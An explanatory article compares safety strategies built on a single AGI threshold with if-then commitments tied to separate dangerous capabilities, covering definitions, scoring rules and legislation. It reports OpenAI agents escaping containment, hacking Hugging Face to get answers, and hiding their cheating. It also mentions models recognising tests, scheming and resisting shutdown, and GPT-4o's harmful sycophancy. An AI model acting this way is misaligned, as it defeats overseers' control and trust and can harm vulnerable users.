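# General AI as one target or as separate capabilities in safety strategy

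## Background: what safety strategies aim at and what a threshold does

An AI safety strategy is a plan for preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. The AI company, government regulator or research funder that writes one has to decide what to prepare for. In a single-threshold approach, the main decisions depend on one event, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A separate-capabilities approach lists particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or coaching a novice through the production of a pathogen, and sets a response to each.

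The choice affects when developers take precautions. A developer that plans around AGI will want to know how far off it is, and may put off its most expensive precautions until it looks close. A developer that works from a list of dangerous capabilities may have to restrict a model that is mediocre at most jobs because it gives good advice on one dangerous one. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy outlet Transformer, argues for the list. People disagree about what would count as AGI, so sceptics can dismiss the whole subject, and the bar is high enough to make AGI feel remote. But an ill-intentioned biologist needs only a model that is strong in biology. The article grants that some risks depend on AGI, such as loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. This is a large concession for a reader who worries mainly about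 that outcome.

### The basic terms

Both approaches deal with general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, in contrast to narrow AI, which does one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI already exists, and it need not be AGI. A chatbot that translates, writes code and summarises contracts is general-purpose even if it falls well short of people at other tasks. The report reserves "AGI" for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, though other writers use different standards. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, a web browser or a filter on its answers.

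A capability is what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it properly, while a propensity is what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes testing whether a model could cause extreme harm from testing whether it would. A model may be able to compose a believable lie, predict the listener's reaction and keep track of what to withhold, yet almost never lie. A model can also have a troublesome propensity with no remarkable ability behind it, as when a chatbot often invents facts.

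Access is what the system can reach, such as the internet, a payment account or laboratory equipment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to consider capabilities, propensities and access as sources of risk, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The three interact. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that a model with internet access can do more, including more harm, so it probably needs stricter tests.

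People disagree about how much an AI's access to tools and other systems should count in judging how dangerous it is. In the forum discussion *Where are the red lines for AI*, one side compares a capable but disconnected AI to dynamite, which people treat as dangerous even with no match nearby. At least one participant rejected the comparison. Treating a disconnected model as dangerous seems sound for a developer who cannot be sure what someone will later connect it to. It helps a tester less, because the tester still has to choose which tools to give the model. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing both with and without tools.

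A threat model describes how an AI capability could lead to serious harm. For the harm to occur, someone must also want to cause it and have the money and materials, and existing defences must fail. For example, a weapon that requires made-to-order DNA is harder to build if suppliers screen their customers, however good the AI's advice is.

An evaluation is a systematic test of a model or system, and elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. Weak elicitation gives false reassurance because it understates what the system can do. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps could significantly improve its performance, an ability it already had but nobody had known how to elicit.

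A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious users, and guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Guarding the weights supports the other safeguards, since someone who steals the weights can remove the refusal training.

### How an if-then commitment works

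The separate-capabilities approach usually takes the form of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea through one extended example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Setting a threshold begins with identifying a harm, such as someone with no special training making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Few people currently have the skill to do this, and fewer still have both the skill and the desire. Not every harm warrants a threshold. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing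 more than $10 billion. It also excludes risks that a developer could remove quickly and cheaply, because these don't require an elaborate commitment in advance.

The next element is the ability that the harm requires, which here is giving interactive advice as well as a human expert can. This includes answering questions, looking at a photograph of a failed experiment, and working out what went wrong. Karnofsky calls this kind of ability a tripwire capability.

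The commitment must also specify how much help counts, because a library "can help with weapons" too. In the illustrative threshold, a malicious user has a college education but no deep expertise, has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and has a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help. These numbers are debatable, but two testers who accept them are at least looking for the same thing. That is harder to guarantee with phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky found in OpenAI's framework at the time.

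Testing is the hardest part. The ideal experiment, which no one can run, would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a messaging app, to learn where in the process advice matters most, and then turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest option is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

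The simple tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to manage it, but a model that passes may still be far from it. Once models start passing, a developer has to run harder, more expensive tests or assume that the model can do the real task. Karnofsky therefore proposes designing "limit evals" in advance, the most demanding tests that anyone could actually run, so that the simpler tests have a definite standard to approximate. A developer can also leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

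The last part is the safeguard. In the example, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

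Threshold commitments are attractive partly for political reasons. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both sign one, because the second person believes the commitment will require little beyond testing.

### What a threshold adds, and where it strains

Setting a threshold means deciding on a limit in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, gives two reasons to do this. Some safeguards take a long time to prepare, and a developer that has not fixed its limits beforehand will tend to weigh risks and benefits ad hoc. The brief compares several quantities that a developer could set the limit on. Computing power used in training is easy to measure but only a loose guide to danger, because better algorithms let a smaller model do what once took a larger one.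 Estimated risk, such as the yearly probability of a given number of deaths, is closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for advanced AI. Capability falls between the two and has become the usual choice. In a newer variant, the developer starts with the outcomes it finds intolerable and asks whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to them.

Under this scheme, AGI is also a capability threshold, but a very broad one. The two approaches differ in how many thresholds they use and how wide a range of capabilities each threshold covers.

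Thresholds have been hard to apply in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. No test had shown that the models could give such help. In effect, the threshold had changed from a demonstrated capability to one that could not be ruled out, which is more cautious but leaves more to the developer's judgement. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use, so test results are less reassuring.

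Another complaint is that people move a threshold as AI gets close to it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine what commitments they would have written in 2020. They might have promised to halt development if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and models have since done that or come close. This is a fair point about human habits, but it applies equally to any strategy that waits for AGI, because people can also change what "AGI" means.

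A list of harms can also leave some out. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment essay that today's lists may look ill-conceived later, and that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than damage that builds up through many small incidents. Gaps in the lists matter somewhat less because different threat models often call for the same protection. Strong security for model weights, for example, helps against both weapons and hacking risks, and quite possibly against risks no one has thought of yet.

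### Where the two approaches come from

The single-threshold approach is the older one. It grew out of writing about machines that reach human level in general and then pass it, from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 speculation about an "ultraintelligent machine" to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Planning around one such event persists in more practical work. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* is about what an imaginary company called Magma should do if it expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years to prepare before anyone else is likely to deploy it. *The Checklist*, an essay written by someone at Anthropic but not on its behalf, plans around broadly human-level AI, roughly defined as a drop-in replacement for people in every job that can be done remotely.

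The separate-capabilities approach took shape in 2023. In May of that year Shevlane and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups, proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities and published a table of nine:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
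- AI development
- situational awareness (telling, for instance, whether one is under test)
- self-proliferation (escaping and running copies of oneself)

Some of this testing had already begun. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and outside testers had examined GPT-4's skill at cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals.

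The abilities in the table are related, and long-horizon planning helps with nearly all the others. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst scenarios to combine several of the abilities, and suggested judging a model by its whole capability profile. They also observed that dangerous-capability results often correlate with a model's overall capabilities. They worried that a developer that saw a rival's results might learn it was falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The correlation is also an early hint that the listed abilities may not change independently.

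Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised policies of their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve had published them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the concept. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* traces the phrase "if-then commitments" to a 2024 policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others.

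Karnofsky's two essays of that autumn and winter tried to give the reasoning that the company documents had mostly left out. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed the financial interest. The second essay proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes. Two concern cyber operations, one concerns persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky always expected such promises to need the backing of regulation. In February 2026, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the company's retreat from "hard commitments" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

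The two lines of thought overlap in both people and content. Karnofsky contributed to both, since *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* responds to an earlier post of his. The sixth and last tripwire is AI that can do the work of a leading company's research teams, and the jobs of the drop-in remote worker in *The Checklist* explicitly include AI research and development. That tripwire is broad enough to be close to a general threshold.

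### Four decisions that depend on the choice

The first decision is what to test. A strategy built around AGI needs measures of how a model compares with people across many kinds of work. If the strategy instead starts from a list of separate capabilities, it needs a test for each threat model, and experts such as virologists or penetration testers who can judge whether the test resembles the real task.

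A developer can set one threshold that triggers every precaution at once, separate thresholds for different capabilities, or both. With separate thresholds, a model may be over the one for hacking and well under the one for biology. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, sets a general capability threshold first and keeps separate thresholds for specific hazards.

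Forecasting changes too, because a single threshold needs only one date with a range around it, whereas a list of abilities needs a date for each, and the earliest may matter most. Helen Toner, a researcher quoted in Transformer, has suggested asking about "timelines till things get crazy", which means forecasting when the effects on society will arrive, without defining AGI.

The remaining decision is which capabilities to advance first. A funder who thinks capabilities can arrive separately may try to develop the protective ones early, for example by paying for AI that finds and patches software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. If capabilities rise together, funders have much less control over the order, and a model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers.

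## General AI as a single threshold: definitions and what would follow from crossing it

A strategy that ties decisions to AGI needs a way to tell when AGI has arrived. For years the choice of definition made little practical difference. As Toner argued in 2026, an AI that progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human would meet all the usual definitions at about the same time. Real models are very good at some things and poor at others, so they have met some definitions while falling well short of others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious commentators announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

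### The main definitions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The charter includes no test or list of jobs, so nobody can score a model against this definition. It also does not specify whether physical work counts.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th. The levels above these are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman." The percentiles include only adults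 with the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI". A September 2025 revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and kept the 2023 ratings. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI, level 2, best fits most earlier definitions, while OpenAI's is closer to Exceptional AGI, level 4, so two people can use "AGI" to mean systems two levels apart. The scale also has only two categories for breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees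 of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. The paper counts an AI as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To measure this, it adapts human cognitive tests to AI, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. The tests cover ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

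| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

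In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the scores are well out of date. They deliberately left physical skills and specialised job knowledge out of their definition.

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), doesn't combine its scores into a total. It lists its own ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For a skill such as programming, this is a much lower bar than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults, since most people in such a sample can't program. So far the only profiles are of hypothetical systems, partly because good tests of several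 faculties don't exist yet.

Superintelligence is a higher standard. Hendrycks and colleagues, following Bostrom, define it as AI that far outperforms people at mental work in "virtually all domains of interest". Toner considers this term fuzzy too, but thinks it still works as a rough direction because superintelligence is further away.

### How the rule for combining abilities changes the answer

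Each of these definitions needs a rule for combining many abilities into one verdict. Under "most," a system passes if it meets the standard on more than half of the tasks, however badly it does on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues add up points, which amounts to averaging. "Virtually all" comes close to judging a system by its weakest domain.

Suppose a system scores 100 in seven domains, 60 in two and 10 in one, and people agree to call anything at 80 or above AGI.

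| Rule | Calculation | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Domains at 80 or above | 7 of 10 | Yes, if "most" is enough |
| Arithmetic mean | (7 × 100 + 2 × 60 + 10) / 10 | 83 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Tenth root of (100⁷ × 60² × 10) | about 72 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 10 / (7/100 + 2/60 + 1/10) | about 49 | No |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 10 | No |

The amount of progress measured also depends on the rule. If the developer raises the weakest domain from 10 to 40, the arithmetic mean rises only three points, to 86. The geometric mean rises from 72 to 82, which is enough to count as AGI under that rule.

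Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the means and the minimum as versions of a single formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The lower p is, the less strong domains can make up for weak ones. Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5, using a slightly earlier total of 58, and got 58 with the arithmetic mean, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. The true geometric mean would also be 0, because GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, but Fourati replaced that zero with a tiny positive number.

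Fourati proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. As support, Fourati notes that 24 is closer than 58 to the 10 to 18 percent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason why percentages on two different scales should match.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a similar reason. A system that scores 90 percent on speed and nothing on storing memories still gets nine points towards AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

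The objection applies to their progress score more than to their definition. No domain can earn more than ten points, so a system reaches 100 only by getting full marks in every domain, and at that score the average and the minimum are the same. But 100 is an odd threshold for triggering safety measures. One of the hundred points is for musical judgement, such as hearing which of two notes is higher, so a model that lacked only that ability would score 99 and would not be AGI. A lower threshold would be more sensible, but setting one again requires choosing how to combine the domain scores.

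### The case for a single threshold

The argument for planning around general AI has four premises:

- Some risks, above all loss of control, need an AI that is competent in many areas at once.
- Broad competence arrives together, over a short period.
- Safeguards that developers built for listed dangers then fail.
- People can agree on one line more easily than on many.

If all four are true, a developer could manage every danger on its list for years and then lose control of a system it had not prepared for. The sensible policy would be to find the threshold and stop before crossing it.

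The best-known version of the argument is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares (2022) described in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expects that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far from anything in their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have done. Soares argues that alignment, meaning the match between what the system pursues and what its developers intended, will predictably fail to carry over. In a follow-up post, Soares described a system sliding into a "well" of AGI capabilities, and expected this to break many of its earlier alignment properties.

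Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those methods for the first system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody gets a second attempt.

### How well the premises hold

Loss of control seems to require several abilities together. An AI that escaped its operators would have to plan, break into computers, hide what it was doing and keep itself running, but this list is much shorter than any definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, as a separate type that could come before or after AGI. An AI could also be AGI without being dangerous in this way. *Definitional alignment before capability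 alignment* (2026) observes that the ten-domain definition excludes autonomous agency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system might meet an economic definition without the independent pursuit of goals that worries people.

A limited loss of control has already happened, without agreement that AGI had arrived. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find answers they needed to complete their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. The incident was nowhere near a takeover, but it suggests that a particular combination of abilities matters more than competence at everything.

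The claim that the abilities making up broad competence arrive together looks weaker. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose from 4 to 10 in mathematics and from 0 to 7 in reasoning, but did not change in long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval or speed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the share of variation in test scores explained by one common factor fell from 92 to 64 percent, though the later figure rests on only four models.

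Soares could fairly reply that the sharp left turn concerns future systems, and that uneven progress now does not rule out a jump later. Morris and colleagues suggest how one might happen, since an AI that can learn new skills may improve faster at everything else. GPT-5 could not store what it learned, so a developer that solved this problem might see several weak areas improve quickly. But the jump would then come from one identifiable capability, which a developer could watch for directly.

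Whether safeguards would fail is harder to judge. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares Soares's view with the opposite one, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. In Byrnes's account, optimists argue that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can apply it in a very wide range of situations, including new ones, while pessimists question whether the AI really has that motivation in the first place. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, thinks the two sides disagree partly because optimists tend to picture an AI that people keep watching and correcting, while pessimists tend to picture one that acts largely on its own.

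Supervision also affects which safeguards are at risk. Teaching a model to refuse questions about pathogens protects against a malicious user but does little about a model that pursues its own goals. This is a serious gap in a list of misuse dangers, but adding autonomy and concealment to the list could fill it without drawing a single line at AGI. Soares's argument depends on a stronger claim, that no safeguard tested on weaker systems will hold on the stronger one. Nobody can check this in advance, which is a reason for caution but also means there is very little direct evidence for or against the claim.

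A single threshold is easier to state, which can help people agree on it. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. People with very different worries can support such a call because they don't have to agree on a test for superintelligence.

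A single threshold for AGI is hard to apply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), Forrester declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the consultancy's own criteria for AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had access to much the same results and runs one of the tests Astra did well on, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

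### Objections to AGI as a milestone and as a goal

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, reject the idea of AGI as a single event. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because everyone could see when it worked and its effects were immediate. They argue that neither would be true of AGI, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI will have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

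"AI as Normal Technology" bases much of its case on how slowly technology spreads. Before AI can transform an industry, companies have to develop reliable products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to adapt their laws. This took decades with electricity and computing. The paper also distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let the system do. However capable AI becomes, people can decide to keep it under supervision, and businesses will have good reasons to do so.

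Kapoor and Narayanan also see a flaw in each way of defining AGI. A definition based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describes the state of the world. Even the cleverest AI can't outperform medical researchers if society doesn't let it run experiments on people. A definition based on humanlike inner workings is hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. One based on test scores encourages developers to build systems that score well on the tests without being useful.

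In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra challenged the argument that AI will spread slowly. She asked Narayanan what would happen if AI got better at transferring what it learns from areas with plenty of data to areas with little. It might then need much less practice inside each real organisation, and Narayanan expects the need for that practice to slow adoption. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about catastrophes than about the economy, because a terrorist does not have to wait for industry to reorganise, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise.

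That incident also complicates the distinction between capability and power. OpenAI had chosen the agents' environment, but the agents got out of it. Skill at hacking is a capability, and it can give an AI power that nobody granted it. People's control over an AI's environment therefore depends partly on what the AI can do, though this doesn't show that supervision is hopeless.

Kapoor and Narayanan look right so far on the narrower question of whether an announcement of AGI matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the creation of AGI. Chief executive Sam Altman had already said that such a declaration would have no significance and, according to Information Age, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Meanwhile, OpenAI was strengthening its protections against misuse of Astra in cybersecurity, citing the model's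 capabilities in that area as a reason. Kapoor and Narayanan want early warning of one specific development, AI that rapidly improves AI, and they note that AGI could arrive well before or well after it. That position is fairly close to a separate-capabilities approach, although they expect much less danger than most people who favour one.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal and describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about goals. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The others are bad science that grows out of vague concepts, presenting goals that involve political or ethical choices as purely technical, goals chosen through luck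 or money, and the exclusion of people and disciplines from setting goals. They recommend many specific goals instead of a single general one.

Someone who favours a single safety threshold can accept nearly all of this, because people may want to define AGI precisely in order to stop short of it rather than to reach it. The illusion of consensus is also avoidable, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding it by examining the disagreements openly. Generality debt is a more serious problem for safety planning. A company that promises to take strong precautions "at AGI" has put off deciding which abilities call for which precautions, and it may have to decide in a hurry.

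Toner suggests instead that people name the change they expect and what would cause it. Possible milestones include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that could supply its own energy and chips and so no longer need people. These milestones are still broad, but each comes with a reason to care about it.

### Promises, contracts and bills that depend on general AI

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise to prevent a late race that left no time for safety. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, cites the charter as evidence that OpenAI put its charitable purpose above competition.

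The promise would be difficult to enforce. Someone would have to estimate a rival's chance of reaching AGI, and with a vague definition OpenAI could nearly always say the chance was below half. OpenAI would also have to find the rival's values acceptable. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he gives no numerical trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after *Our principles* came out.

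OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI. Microsoft's licence did not originally cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. That gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. The two companies reportedly settled on a test of whether the AI could generate $100 billion in profit, which has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of measure because narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions. Profit is useful as a contract term because accountants can check it, but it would be nearly useless as a safety threshold because a dangerous model might earn nothing.

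In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less would also depend on that declaration, because Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those that came after AGI.

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity,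 including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

The first half of that definition is much closer to AGI than to superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues use the word, because a system only has to match people, and a "broad range" of domains is less than virtually all of them. On a generous reading, it might already cover the leading models of 2026. The second half describes a single catastrophic ability, which a system could in principle have without general competence.

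The sponsors also list specific capabilities. Their agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. MeriTalk reports that the bill would prohibit systems with such capabilities outright, and a November 2026 article in Reason describes a ban on systems with listed "precursor" traits. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also combines a general definition with specific dangers. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it defines superintelligence by long autonomous operation, human-level performance across most domains and the potential to modify itself to evade human control. It also names dangers such as weaponisation and "scheming behavior", which includes deceiving human operators or hiding capabilities.

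A regulator can test for the items on the lists. For example, an inspector can order a model to shut down and see whether it complies. To enforce a ban on models that match people across a broad range of tasks, the inspector would first have to decide which tasks to test, which people to compare the model with, and how many failures to allow.

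## What it means for capabilities to be separable

A list of dangerous capabilities is only useful if people can deal with the items one at a time. It is hard to say whether they can, partly because "separable" has at least four meanings:

- Capabilities are separable in measurement if testers can give each one its own score.
- They are separable in variation if the scores can move independently, so that one model leads in biology and another in hacking.
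- They are separable in training if a developer can raise or remove one and leave the rest roughly as they were.
- They are separable in consequences if one of them is enough for serious harm.

None of these kinds of separability implies any of the others. Testers can measure biology and hacking skills separately even if every new model improves at both. Models can also differ in ways that a test misses. One model may find software flaws but plan badly, while another may plan well but find no flaws, and both will fail a realistic hacking test with the same score.

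Whether two abilities vary together across existing models is a different question from whether a developer can train a model to have one without the other. Statistics on test scores address the first question, and experiments in removing a single ability address the second. Two abilities may rise together across fifty models only because every developer was adding computing power and similar data. A developer who left out one kind of data might still get one ability without the other. Models can also differ in ways that nobody knows how to produce on purpose. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, but that result doesn't show how to build a model with a good memory and no mathematics.

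Whether capabilities can be developed separately is a different question from whether a given harm requires them together. Even if hacking skill always came with general programming skill, a criminal might need only the hacking. Conversely, a developer might be able to add or remove planning, concealment and hacking one by one, even though a particular disaster would require all three.

Different safety plans need different kinds of separability. A threshold for hacking ability needs a test for hacking and a reason to think that hacking alone can do serious damage. The threshold still works if hacking ability always improves along with everything else. A plan to develop protective abilities before dangerous ones needs a much stronger kind of separability, where someone can raise one ability while holding back another.

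### Four hard cases

| Case | Measurement | Variation | Training | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmless alone |
| Protein-design model | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Yes | Possibly enough for a skilled user |
| General model with hacking withheld | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Possibly enough for anyone who gets access |
| Persuasive chatbot, weak elsewhere | Poorly | Yes | Not shown | Enough to harm some users |

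A chess engine's ability is about as separable as an ability can be. Its rating measures its strength, and its programmers built it only to play chess. It also pursues a goal, and the forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* uses a chess program as an example of limited agency. But its only actions are moves in a game, so its superhuman skill puts nobody in danger.

A specialised protein-design model proposes molecules that should fold into a certain shape or stick to a chosen target, but it can't hold a conversation or plan a trip. Testing it takes longer than testing a chess engine, because someone has to make the protein to find out whether the design works. How dangerous the model is depends heavily on the user. A trained biologist with a laboratory may need only the design, while a novice would also need help making and testing the protein.

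Suppose a developer lets vetted security workers use a general model for hacking and makes the public version refuse. The developer has separated access to hacking but not the ability itself, because the model can still hack. Anyone who gets round the refusals or steals the weights can use that ability.

The persuasive chatbot is the hardest to measure because persuasion depends on the listener. A model that fails to persuade most people may strongly influence someone who is lonely or ill, and an average score would hide this. Transformer cites the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, its habit of flattering and agreeing with users, as arguably a sign of powerful persuasion, and adds that it may have played a significant role in several suicides. The example is imperfect because sycophancy is a propensity at least as much as a capability, and GPT-4o was broadly capable for its time. Still,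 the chatbot did not need to be good at mathematics or long-range planning to hurt someone who trusted it.

### Why narrow AI can be dangerous, and where the argument stops

The argument that AI need not be general to be dangerous depends on separability in consequences. Transformer gives further examples, such as large-scale cyberattacks and helping a non-expert build a dirty bomb, and compares a narrow but dangerous model to a toddler with a gun. The article also predicts that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

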